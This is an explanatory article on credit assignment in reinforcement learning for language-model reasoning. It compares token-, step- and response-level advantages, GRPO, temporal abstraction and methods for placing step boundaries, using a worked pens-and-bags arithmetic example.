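# Dividing language-model reasoning into discrete steps for credit assignment

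## What is credit assignment in language-model reasoning?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision in a sequence contributed to the final result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a question, and in the most common kind of training it receives a single reward, for the answer. That reward does not distinguish the parts of the reasoning that helped from those that did not.

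Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 core methods for credit assignment from between January 2024 and July 2026. One approach is to divide the reasoning into discrete steps and treat each step as a single decision that the training method can compare, score and reinforce separately.

### Tokens, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing what to do next is called a policy, so the language model is the policy. Training adjusts the model to make some choices more likely and others less likely.

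Models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate reasoning, known as chain-of-thought, before the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes early work that used prompts to elicit this reasoning, either by showing the model a few worked examples or by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Free-form chain-of-thought is continuous text with no required step boundaries or step types.

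Suppose 12 boxes hold 8 pens each, 15 of the pens are faulty, and the rest go into bags of 9. How many bags do they fill? The solution has three steps: 12 × 8 = 96 pens, 96 − 15 = 81 good pens, and 81 ÷ 9 = 9 bags.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy. Because sampling involves chance, the same model can solve a problem on one rollout and fail on the next. Suppose a failed rollout begins with 12 × 8 = 96 and continues with 96 − 15 = 71. The model then divides 71 by 9, gets 7 full bags with 8 pens left over, and answers 7. The first step is right, the second is wrong, and the third is a correct calculation on a wrong number.

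An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a simple check in which the model marks its final answer and a short program extracts it, compares it with the known solution, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the check usually runs the model's code against a set of tests. The working doesn't affect the reward, so a rollout that multiplied 12 by 8 and got 98 would go on to get 83 pens, fill 9 bags with 2 pens left over, and still receive the full reward.

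A process reward, by contrast, goes to an intermediate step. A grader could mark 96 as right and 71 as wrong, if there is a reliable way to judge steps.

### States, actions, values and advantages

We need a few more terms to say what a step was worth. The state is the situation in which the policy makes its next choice. For reasoning, Zhang defines it as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, which is the same as a prefix. The action is the policy's choice, which adds text to the prefix.

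The value of a state, written V(s), is the expected reward if the policy carries on from there. When the reward is either 1 or 0, the value is simply the chance of reaching a correct answer. A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected reward after taking action *a* in state *s* and then carrying on. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's average from the same prefix. Lambert points out that the calculation is easier for language models, because the state after an action is the old text with the new text appended. If there are no intermediate rewards and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, an action's advantage is the value of the text after it minus the value of the text before it.

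Suppose the model solves the pens problem half the time, so the problem alone has a value of 0.5. After the correct 96, the chance of success rises to 0.6. After the incorrect 71, it falls to 0, assuming the model never notices the slip. The three steps of the failed rollout then have advantages of +0.1, −0.6 and 0.

These add up to −0.5, which equals the rollout's reward (0) minus the value of the problem (0.5), because the intermediate values cancel in the sum. Credit assignment is a question of how to divide that total among the actions. The total is fairly easy to estimate by sampling several rollouts of the same problem and averaging their rewards. The intermediate values are harder to estimate because nobody observes them directly.

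All of this leaves open what counts as one action. There are three usual choices, and each divides the same solution differently:

| Action | How the pens solution divides | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 12 / × / 8 / = / 96 / . / 96 / − / 15 / and so on | 18 |
| Step | 12 × 8 = 96. / 96 − 15 = 81. / 81 ÷ 9 = 9. | 3 |
| Whole response | 12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 15 = 81. 81 ÷ 9 = 9. | 1 |

The count of 18 tokens assumes one token for each number or symbol, but the actual count depends on the model. If each token is an action, there is a separate state, and so a separate value, before each token. If each step is an action, only the states at step boundaries matter. If the whole response is one action, the only state is the original problem, which makes this what reinforcement-learning researchers call a bandit problem. Agents, which are models that browse the web or run programs over many rounds,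 have another natural unit, the round or turn. Zhang treats everything an agent writes in one turn as a single action.

The visible steps in a solution need not match the units to which training assigns credit. One training method may score the three-step solution above as a single action, while another may divide continuous text with no marked boundaries into steps. Writing in steps could make a model more accurate even if credit assignment stayed the same, so a gain from a stepwise format is not, on its own, evidence of better credit assignment.

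### How GRPO assigns credit

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models.

Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the value at every token, so each token gets its own advantage. DeepSeek gave two reasons for dropping this network. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation. It is also difficult to train to be accurate at every token, because usually only the last token receives a reward.

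GRPO replaces those predictions with a comparison. For each problem, the policy produces a group of rollouts, and each rollout receives a reward. The advantage of a rollout is then:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

GRPO uses the group mean to estimate the value of the bare problem. It gives every token in a rollout the same advantage and does not estimate the value of any later prefix.

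Suppose the model attempts the pens problem four times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantage is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure.

| Rollout | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96, 81, 9 | 9 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 96, 81, 9 | 9 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 96, 71, 7 remainder 8 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
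| 4 | 96, 10 remainder 6 (skips the faulty pens) | 10 | 0 | −1 |

This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than the group size would give ±0.87 and change nothing important.

The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and it averages over the length of each rollout, but neither feature changes how credit is divided between the steps. In the third rollout, the correct 12 × 8 = 96, the mistaken subtraction and the division that follows all get −1. With the invented values above, they should get +0.1, −0.6 and 0. GRPO divides the rollout's total of −0.5 by the standard deviation and applies the full result to every token.

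The opposite error also occurs. If the rollout that computed 98 pens had been in the group, its wrong multiplication would have received the same positive advantage as the correct ones.

The harm this does depends on what the other rollouts contain. All four rollouts in the table open with the same correct product, so the upward and downward pushes on those tokens roughly cancel. The wording of long rollouts usually diverges early, and a correct step whose wording appears only in a failed rollout takes the full penalty, with nothing in the group to offset it. These errors should tend to average out over a very large number of rollouts, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but with fewer rollouts they make the updates noisy.

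Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails, as Lambert notes. If a fraction *p* of the rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). One success among 16 rollouts therefore gets +3.87, while the 15 failures get −0.26 each. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division to avoid this extra weighting. When all the rollouts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. Many developers therefore select training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

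### How outcome rewards became standard

Developers first made reinforcement learning a routine part of language-model training to fit models to human preferences. Starting with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, they trained a reward model on people's comparisons between responses, then trained the language model to score well on it. Zhang estimates that responses in this period were about 500 tokens long.

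During 2024 and 2025, direct checks of the answer replaced the reward model in training for reasoning. The approach got its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from the work on Tülu 3, a 2024 model that Lambert helped to build. The Tülu 3 run used only around 10,000 prompts. In Lambert's account, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first successful deployments of this type of training, and the rest of the industry soon made it a priority. He lists more than two dozen notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025 alone.

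*DeepSeek-R1* provides unusually detailed evidence that the approach works. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model in the paper, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, with 16 rollouts per question. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was enclosed in tags, but not on what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Training with uniform credit can therefore produce large gains, and any method that assigns credit to steps has to improve on that baseline.

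That baseline is still in use. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Meta, 2026) describes contemporary methods as assigning a single outcome reward uniformly across all tokens. DeepSeek continues to train its specialist models with GRPO, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It then merges more than ten of them into one final model, which learns from the specialists' token probabilities rather than from an outcome reward.

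The biggest change has been in the length of rollouts. The GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* had a maximum of 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero began with a limit of 32,768, which DeepSeek raised to 65,536 late in training, and the company has since built its training infrastructure to handle sequences of a million tokens. Typical rollouts are shorter than these limits. Zhang puts them at about 500 tokens for easy school mathematics and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agent rollouts routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

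The number of rewards has not grown with the length of rollouts. One agent training run in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) sampled 8 sequences per prompt, each up to 80,000 tokens long, using a method related to GRPO that calculates advantages in the same way. Each group yields eight rewards for as many as 640,000 tokens. Zhang considers uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts but becomes less informative as they lengthen. If a long agent task fails, a wrong tool call in the third turn receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

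## Why might larger steps make credit easier to assign?

GRPO spreads a failed rollout's penalty over every token, including the correct ones. A training method could avoid this by estimating a separate advantage for each step. It could also estimate one for each token, so preferring steps requires a reason to think the larger unit would work better.

### Step advantages add up

Take the failed pens rollout again, but suppose the model sometimes catches a wrong subtraction and corrects it. Its chance of success is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the first step, 0.1 after the wrong subtraction and 0 at the end, which gives these advantages:

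| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 96 − 15 = 71 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 71 ÷ 9 = 7 remainder 8 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The division gets −0.1 even though the arithmetic is correct, because the model passed up its last opportunity to fix the mistake.

The split has changed, but the total is still −0.5, the reward minus the starting value. The intermediate values cancel for any number of steps. If V₀ is the value of the problem and V₁, V₂ and so on are the values after each step, then for K steps:

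(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_K − V_{K−1}) = V_K − V₀

V_K is the reward itself, because by then the answer is complete.

The total credit is the same wherever the boundaries fall. Merging the last two steps gives one step with an advantage of −0.6, and splitting the subtraction into tokens gives several small advantages that add up to −0.5. Larger steps do, however, affect how hard it is to measure each step's share of the credit.

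### Fewer units and larger effects

One way to estimate the value of a prefix is to sample N continuations from it and count how many succeed. Doing this before and after a step estimates the step's advantage. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li, 2026) uses this procedure to compare tokens with steps.

The random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to √N, whether the text between the two prefixes is one token or a whole paragraph. The size of the effect is what differs. To get the sign of an advantage of size Δ right, with an error probability of at most α, it is enough to sample this many continuations from each prefix:

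N ≥ (2 ÷ Δ²) × ln(2 ÷ α)

For the wrong subtraction, Δ is 0.5, and an error probability of 5% requires 30 continuations. If the model wrote that step in ten tokens and each one lowered the chance of success by 0.05, each token would need about 2,950 continuations, roughly 100 times as many. Measuring all ten tokens would take about 1,000 times as much sampling as measuring the step. When the drop is spread evenly over *m* tokens, the number of continuations grows by a factor of about m² per token and m³ overall.

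This calculation assumes that credit is diffuse, with many tokens in the step each contributing a little. He and Li acknowledge that a few decisive tokens may carry most of the credit instead. If one token accounts for the whole −0.5, its effect is as easy to detect as the step's, and the m² penalty disappears for that token. The wrong subtraction looks more like this case, since nothing goes wrong until the model writes 71.

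### A shorter horizon

The horizon is the number of decisions between an action and the reward. Researchers were shortening it long before language models through temporal abstraction, which means planning and learning with courses of action that last several time steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called these courses of action "options". An option consists of a policy for choosing actions while it runs, a condition for ending it, and a set of states in which it can begin. An option for opening a door might include reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. It can begin wherever there is a door and ends when the door is open.

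Their main example is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. An agent moves one cell at a time, and a third of its moves go in the wrong direction. The planning method, value iteration, repeatedly updates each cell's value using the values of the places the agent can reach next. In a test with the goal in a hallway, accurate values spread outwards by one cell per round when the agent planned with single moves. When it planned with options for walking to a hallway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

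The advantage depended on where the options ended. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it. Planning with both hallway options and single moves closely approximated the correct values by the fourth round. Sutton and colleagues warned that temporal abstraction can greatly reduce the computation needed for planning but can also increase it "if used indiscriminately".

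Language-model researchers have borrowed only part of this idea. In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) group consecutive tokens into "macro actions". The language model is the policy within every group, and a group can begin anywhere, so they only need to specify where it ends. Blocks of *n* tokens reduce the number of decisions in a T-token response from T to T/n, which they expect to make the updates less noisy.

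Treating a group of tokens as a single action helps only if it leads to better estimates of the advantages. The grouping itself changes very little, because the probability of a step is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. If every step in a rollout received the same advantage, the update would be the same as GRPO's, apart from the limits on the update's size.

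Chai and colleagues tested this with a version of PPO whose value network learned values for blocks of tokens instead of single tokens. The model still wrote ordinary text, so the comparison separates the effect of assigning credit to blocks from the effect of writing in steps. With blocks, a 2-billion-parameter model learning to summarise text needed about 1,700 updates to match the reward score that token-level PPO reached after 3,700. Its final score was 1.41, compared with 0.84. On a programming benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the first attempt rose from 6.98% to 9.48%.

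On summaries and dialogue, every block length tested beat single tokens, but the best length varied. Blocks of ten tokens earned the highest reward on dialogue, while treating the whole response as one action earned the highest reward on summaries, although GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred the summaries from blocks of five. Fixed-length blocks also earned more reward than blocks that followed grammatical phrases. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having fewer values to predict, and that the blocks did not need to be meaningful units. None of these tasks involved long reasoning, which was left for future work.

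The benefit in the grid example also depends on the learning method. Hallway options helped because value iteration passes information backwards from one state to the next, and fewer decisions mean the information has to be passed back fewer times. PPO's value network usually learns partly in this way. GRPO takes its reward directly from finished rollouts, so larger steps wouldn't help it in this way.

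### Does credit depend on the wording?

He and Li's second objection to token-level credit is that tokens depend on spelling and formatting as well as on reasoning. The word "indivisible" can be split into tokens in several ways, and "but" can be a different token when it is capitalized or follows a space.

If the tokenizer treats the 71 in the pens problem as one token, that token receives the whole −0.5. If it splits numbers into digits, the 7 receives the −0.5 because it already rules out the correct 81, and the 1 receives about 0. The step's credit is −0.5 in both cases, because it depends only on the values before and after the step.

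That result is exact when two divisions start and end at the same states, but only approximate when the wording changes. "That leaves 71 good pens" creates a different prefix from "96 − 15 = 71", and the model may be more likely to spot the mistake after one than after the other. Step credit also depends on where the step ends, as the merged step with −0.6 showed, so using steps replaces dependence on the tokenizer with dependence on the method that places the boundaries.

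### How much do steps differ within a rollout?

Expected Reasoning-Step Return, or ERSR, is He and Li's method for measuring what a step contributes to the final reward. They sampled solutions to math problems from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model they call the student, and selected 30,000 steps from 6,000 rollouts. For each step, they compared 128 student continuations from each of three starting points: the prefix before the step, that prefix plus the student's step, and that prefix plus a replacement step written by a stronger teacher model.

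| Rollout | Step | Mean advantage | Raised the chance of success | No change | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Student's | +0.032 | 51.6% | 15.9% | 32.6% |
| Successful | Teacher's | +0.007 | 44.8% | 14.0% | 41.2% |
| Failed | Student's | −0.021 | 30.2% | 26.8% | 43.0% |
| Failed | Teacher's | +0.064 | 49.8% | 24.2% | 26.0% |

GRPO would reward every step in the successful rollouts, though about a third of those steps appeared to make success less likely. It would also penalise every step in the failed rollouts, though 30% of those steps appeared to help.

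These percentages probably overstate how often GRPO pushes in the wrong direction. With 128 continuations from each prefix, the standard error of a step's estimated advantage can be as large as 0.06, about twice the average effect in successful rollouts. Some harmless steps will therefore look harmful because their continuations were unlucky. The averages are more reliable because each one covers thousands of steps.

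He and Li used these results to design a training method called R²OPL. It reinforces the student's successful rollouts. For failed rollouts, it moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. It makes larger updates on problems the student rarely solves.

Sampling 128 continuations at every step would take too much compute during training, so R²OPL uses a simpler signal to adjust the strength of each step's update. It makes the student answer immediately after each step and checks how much the probability of the correct answer has changed. This signal correlates only weakly with a step's measured advantage, at 0.25 in successful rollouts and 0.21 in failed ones.

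Across eight reasoning benchmarks, the student's average score rose from 43.8% to 59.4%, compared with 50.5% for GRPO. Most of that lead came from the teacher's help on failed rollouts, without which the score was 50.0%. The step-level credit adjustment added only 0.6 points, raising the score from 58.8%. It also sped up training, as the full method reached its best score after 250 updates, while the version without the adjustment took 500 to reach its own. A more accurate measure of each step's advantage might have helped more.

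In the same experiment, the untrained student averaged 43.8% with a prompt that required headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", and 43.4% with an ordinary request to reason step by step. All the training methods compared used the prompt with headings, so the format does not explain the differences between them.

### Reusable steps and a smaller set of choices

Larger steps could also help by reducing the number of choices worth considering. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and reinforcement learning in which a model learns from expert data such as human-written code. Its method is called Reasoning as Action Abstractions, or RA3.

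Their theory divides the gap between the trained model and the best possible one into two parts. Mid-training may rule out actions that the model needs, and reinforcement learning may fail to find the best policy using the actions that remain. For the former, they prove that mid-training can rule out unhelpful actions with a number of expert demonstrations proportional to:

|Z̄| × log(|Z| ÷ δ) ÷ σ

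|Z| is the number of possible actions, and |Z̄| is the smallest number that is enough to perform almost optimally on every task. The accepted probability of failure is δ. An action counts as unhelpful if near-optimal policies do not need it on at least a fraction σ of tasks.

This result favours steps only if a small set of them can be reused across many tasks. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, but the formula uses the logarithm of |Z|, which is only ten times as large for these strings as for single tokens. |Z̄| has a more direct effect. A modest list of skills, such as searching a graph level by level, might cover many programming problems, but no short list of exact strings would. Zhang and colleagues argue that the set of useful skills is small, but the theorem does not prove this.

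Their other theorem concerns the horizon and uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which makes a reward worth less for every time step it takes to arrive. An action lasting τ time steps multiplies the value of later rewards by γ^τ. The number of rounds of value iteration needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − γ̄), where γ̄ is the largest expected value of γ^τ for any available action. With γ = 0.99, 1 ÷ (1 − γ̄) is 100 if each action lasts one time step and about 10.5 if each lasts ten, so planning with the longer actions would need about a tenth as many rounds.

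The theorem applies to the same planning method as the rooms example. The RA3 experiments instead use GRPO for reinforcement learning after mid-training. GRPO treats a whole response as one action, so the theorem motivates the method more than it explains the results.

RA3 itself works on Python code. The basic action is one line, and the larger step is a comment describing what the next lines will do. Before each line, the model either writes a short comment or continues directly with the code. Training alternates between two phases:

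1. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to write comments that make the next few human-written lines easier to predict. The reward is the log-probability of those lines, minus a penalty of 0.05 for each comment.
2. The model inserts its comments into the training code and learns to predict the result in the ordinary way, one token at a time.

The penalty encourages the model to write a comment only when it is useful for several lines. With a penalty of 0.05, the model wrote comments before fewer than 40% of lines. With a much smaller penalty, it wrote one before almost every line, which did not reduce the number of decisions. At 0.2, it stopped writing comments, and RA3 became ordinary next-token training.

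Zhang and colleagues trained three models on about a billion tokens of code. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across HumanEval, MBPP and the extended versions of these two programming benchmarks:

| Model | Before mid-training | Next-token training | RA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 |

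RA3 beat next-token training by 4.5 and 4.9 points on the two small models, but by only 1.2 points on the largest. During subsequent GRPO training, the RA3 models learned faster and reached higher final scores.

These gains show that writing in steps, with each intention stated before it is carried out, can help a model learn to program. The comments gave the models additional text that explained the code. The GRPO stage still gave uniform credit to each whole response, so the results do not show whether assigning credit to each intention during reinforcement learning would help further.

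### When a few tokens decide the step

A step can also be too large. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent in a simulated home that must choose between three commands, including "Walk to kitchen", that differ only in the last token. Rewarding the whole command raises the combined probability of its words, but it is unclear how much of the increase goes to "kitchen", the only word that distinguishes this command from the others.

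With a vocabulary of size |V|, there are |V|^m possible commands of *m* tokens. Choosing one token at a time replaces that single decision with *m* decisions, each between |V| alternatives. In RA3's theory, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting reusable skills instead of exact strings.

Moving from whole commands to tokens can introduce an error if the training method discounts at every token, because the early tokens of a long command then receive very little credit. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a command of 128 tokens, the value after the first token includes only about 0.15% of the reward that follows the last token. Wen and colleagues solve this by discounting between commands but not within them. Their method, Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition (POAD), trains a value network to give each token its own credit while keeping the same objective as training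 on whole commands.

In a cooking game and a household simulator, where each situation offers about ten commands of 5 to 10 tokens, POAD learned faster than TWOSOME, a method that gives credit to whole commands, and its final performance was at least as good. POAD also scored higher than TWOSOME on all six household tasks that the agents had not trained on, by between 0.004 and 0.098. The untrained model scored between 0.03 and 0.17 on these tasks. POAD also beat a method that discounted every token, and its lead was larger in a data-science task with commands of up to 128 tokens. TWOSOME can't run on that task because it needs a fixed list of commands, so the only direct evidence for giving credit to tokens rather than whole commands comes from short commands.

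Measurements of mathematical reasoning confirm that credit can be highly concentrated. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 continuations after each token in solutions from seven models to find "cliff tokens", where the chance of success falls by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. In one solution, a model factorising 1,092 wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there failed. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, restarting failed solutions just before the first cliff token gave a 60% chance of success, compared with 23% when restarting just after it.

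Credit is not always concentrated, however. Only 358 of the 1,610 solutions contained a cliff token, though many of the others were solutions to easy problems, where the chance of success would not be expected to fall. A sharp drop also does not always occur at the mistake. In one solution that Ko and colleagues examined, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but neither token was the arithmetic error. The model later corrected itself and reached the right answer. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) also reports that the tokens at which a solution becomes unrecoverable often differ from the ones human annotators mark as errors.

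Decisive tokens often occur in the middle of a step. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) studies points where a solution can branch and finds that 83% of them fall within a key reasoning step or immediately after one. The most common tokens at these points include equals signs, minus signs, digits and variable names. An agent's step can also contain both private reasoning and a command, and *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) criticises step-level methods for treating the two alike.

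### When does each argument hold?

Giving one advantage to a whole step does not systematically reward the wrong tokens. Suppose that after 12 × 8 = 96 the model always writes "96 − 15 =". Five times out of six it then writes 81, which raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7 and gives the step an advantage of +0.1. Once out of six it writes 71, which lowers the chance to 0.1 and gives the step an advantage of −0.5. Over six typical attempts, the advantages given to the tokens in "96 − 15 =" add up to zero, which is correct because those tokens made no difference. Any single attempt still pushes their probabilities up or down, so using a large step adds noise.

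Token-level credit removes that noise if the token values are accurate. Accurate values are most realistic when the value network is trained on many similar situations, as in Wen and colleagues' household tasks. He and Li's calculation of how much sampling is needed does not apply directly there, because the network learns from many rollouts instead of sampling new continuations at every token. Long reasoning is harder because two rollouts rarely share the same text for long, so the network has to predict how each unfamiliar prefix will turn out.

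Steps are better than tokens for assigning credit when the tokens in a step work together, when there are few rollouts, or when the method estimates values by sampling from each prefix. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* argues that token actions are too fine for sparse rewards, and it resamples from the boundaries between complete thoughts. The advantage shrinks as a step grows to include several decisions that could have gone differently. If a correct calculation and a later mistake fall within the same step, they receive the same credit, which dividing the rollout was meant to prevent.

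## Where do the boundaries between steps come from?

The credit a step receives depends on where the step begins and ends. To get steps from ordinary prose, researchers either let the model write freely and then cut up the finished text, or ask it to write one complete thought at a time.

### One trace, three sets of steps

Suppose the model writes the failed pens solution with a blank line after the second calculation:

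> 12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 15 = 71.
>
> 71 ÷ 9 = 7 remainder 8.

As before, the chance of success is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the multiplication, 0.1 after the wrong subtraction and 0 at the end. Suppose also that the model always writes "96 − 15 =" after 96, so the chance is still 0.6 just before it writes 71. With one token for each word, number or symbol, the solution has 20 tokens. Here are three ways to cut it, with the advantage of each step in brackets:

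| Boundary rule | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line | 12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 15 = 71. (−0.4) | 71 ÷ 9 = 7 remainder 8. (−0.1) | |
| Every ten tokens | 12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 15 = (+0.1) | 71. 71 ÷ 9 = 7 remainder 8. (−0.6) | |
| One calculation per step | 12 × 8 = 96. (+0.1) | 96 − 15 = 71. (−0.5) | 71 ÷ 9 = 7 remainder 8. (−0.1) |

Each row adds up to −0.5, and every advantage is the true change in the chance of success across its stretch of text. The rows differ in which tokens share an advantage. The correct multiplication gets −0.4 with blank-line boundaries and +0.1 with the other two kinds of boundary. The division gets −0.6 with ten-token blocks, because it shares a block with the wrong number, and −0.1 otherwise.

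### Line breaks, punctuation and fixed lengths

The simplest way to cut a finished trace is to start a new step at every blank line. *TRACES* (2026) reviews several definitions of a step and finds no consensus, though paragraph breaks seem to be the most widely used. Single sentences are often too small, since one step of mathematical reasoning can take several. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends splitting at line breaks by noting that PRM800K, a large dataset of human ratings for individual solution steps, does the same. The paper acknowledges that segmentation rules have received little direct testing.

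*Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that splitting at every blank line can break up a piece of code, a long algebraic derivation or a list of cases. It therefore splits only where a blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

A rule that works for one model can also fail for another. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) split Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions at blank lines, which produced about 16 steps of 77 tokens each, a sensible size. The rule failed for two models with longer reasoning, so the training method merged neighbouring short steps until each rollout had no more than a target number of steps. A target of 100 produced steps of about 86 tokens.

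Small formatting differences can matter too. The prompt in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) told models to put each step on its own line, but the program split the text at blank lines. If a model followed the instruction exactly, the program treated its output as one long step. Exclusion rates ranged from 0% to 14% across the four models tested.

Reasoning can also be divided at transition words such as "now" and "so". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a program that cuts at such words and merges very short pieces. On 545 solutions written by one 7-billion-parameter model to graduate-level science questions, 91.5% of the program's steps matched those marked by GPT-5 Mini. Almost all the errors were steps that should have been divided further, which made up 8.4% of all steps, or about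 five per solution. The errors were concentrated in a minority of solutions, and 79% of solutions had an error rate of 5% or less. However, the list of transition words was specific to the model, and the comparison measures agreement with another language model's judgement, not with a known correct division.

Fixed-length blocks avoid these questions of style. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides reasoning into blocks of roughly equal length, then moves each boundary to the next line break to avoid splitting a sentence. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, argue that a segment need not be a complete thought. Their method estimates the value at each boundary by sampling continuations, which can be done from any point in the text.

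This is a disagreement about what steps are for. If the aim is only to measure changes in the chance of success, the ten-token blocks in the pens example are legitimate units, and Chai and colleagues got more reward with fixed-length blocks than with grammatical phrases. Complete thoughts are more useful when someone has to judge or replace a step. The block "71. 71 ÷ 9 = 7 remainder 8." is hard to assess on its own because the calculation that produced 71 is in the previous block.

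### Asking a model where a step ends

A language model can place boundaries based on the meaning of the text. *Reasoning Jury* cautions that the model may change the wording if it copies out the whole solution with markers added, and that the boundaries can vary from one attempt to the next.

Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, avoid the copying problem with a method called DART. It divides a solution as follows:

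1. A program cuts the text into small fragments at line breaks and at the ends of sentences.
2. The model reads the solution up to the end of a fragment and generates one token.
3. If that token begins a step marker, the program closes the current step. Otherwise it adds the next fragment to the step and asks again.

The program assembles every step from the original text, so joining the steps reproduces the solution exactly. The prompt defines a step as a self-contained unit, such as an assumption, a calculation or a conclusion, and instructs the model to insert a marker when in doubt. A block of code counts as one step. The prompt also includes one worked example.

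In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solution to a trigonometry problem introduces the half-angle formula with the words "is given by:" and puts the formula on a separate line. Splitting at line breaks would leave an unfinished sentence in one step and an unexplained formula in the next, but DART keeps them together.

DART searches for correct solutions to problems that the model has failed. It selects steps where the model was uncertain, favoring early ones, and at each one it proposes a different step and completes the solution from there. On 6,200 of these problems, DART found at least one correct solution for 48%, compared with 35% for eight fresh attempts per problem. The model was given the correct answer when it proposed alternatives, so this comparison does not show how much the boundaries contributed.

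### Cutting where the model is uncertain

A program can also place boundaries using the probabilities the model assigned to tokens as it wrote them. Guo and colleagues count the tokens whose probability was below a threshold and end a segment after a fixed number of them. They reason that the chance of success is more likely to change where the model could easily have written something else. A stretch of predictable text, such as "96 − 15 =" in the example, should not change it much. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also places boundaries at low-probability tokens, but it uses PPO and calculates advantages only at those boundaries.

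*Pinpointing Crucial Steps* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both uncertainty and transition words to place boundaries. Its training method, Attribution-based Contribution to Policy Optimization (ACPO), measures uncertainty by entropy, which is how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens. ACPO takes the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and keeps as boundaries those that signal a transition, such as "thus", "however" or "first". It then moves the boundaries to the ends of sentences and enforces a minimum distance between them.

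Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that the first token of a step has the highest entropy. Their proof assumes that tokens become more predictable as a step goes on, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The pens example violates this assumption, because the model predicts "96 − 15 =" with near certainty but not the number that follows. The study of branching points described earlier also found that most of them fell within or immediately after a key reasoning step. Placing boundaries by high entropy alone would therefore often split a calculation partway through, which may be why the transition words are needed.

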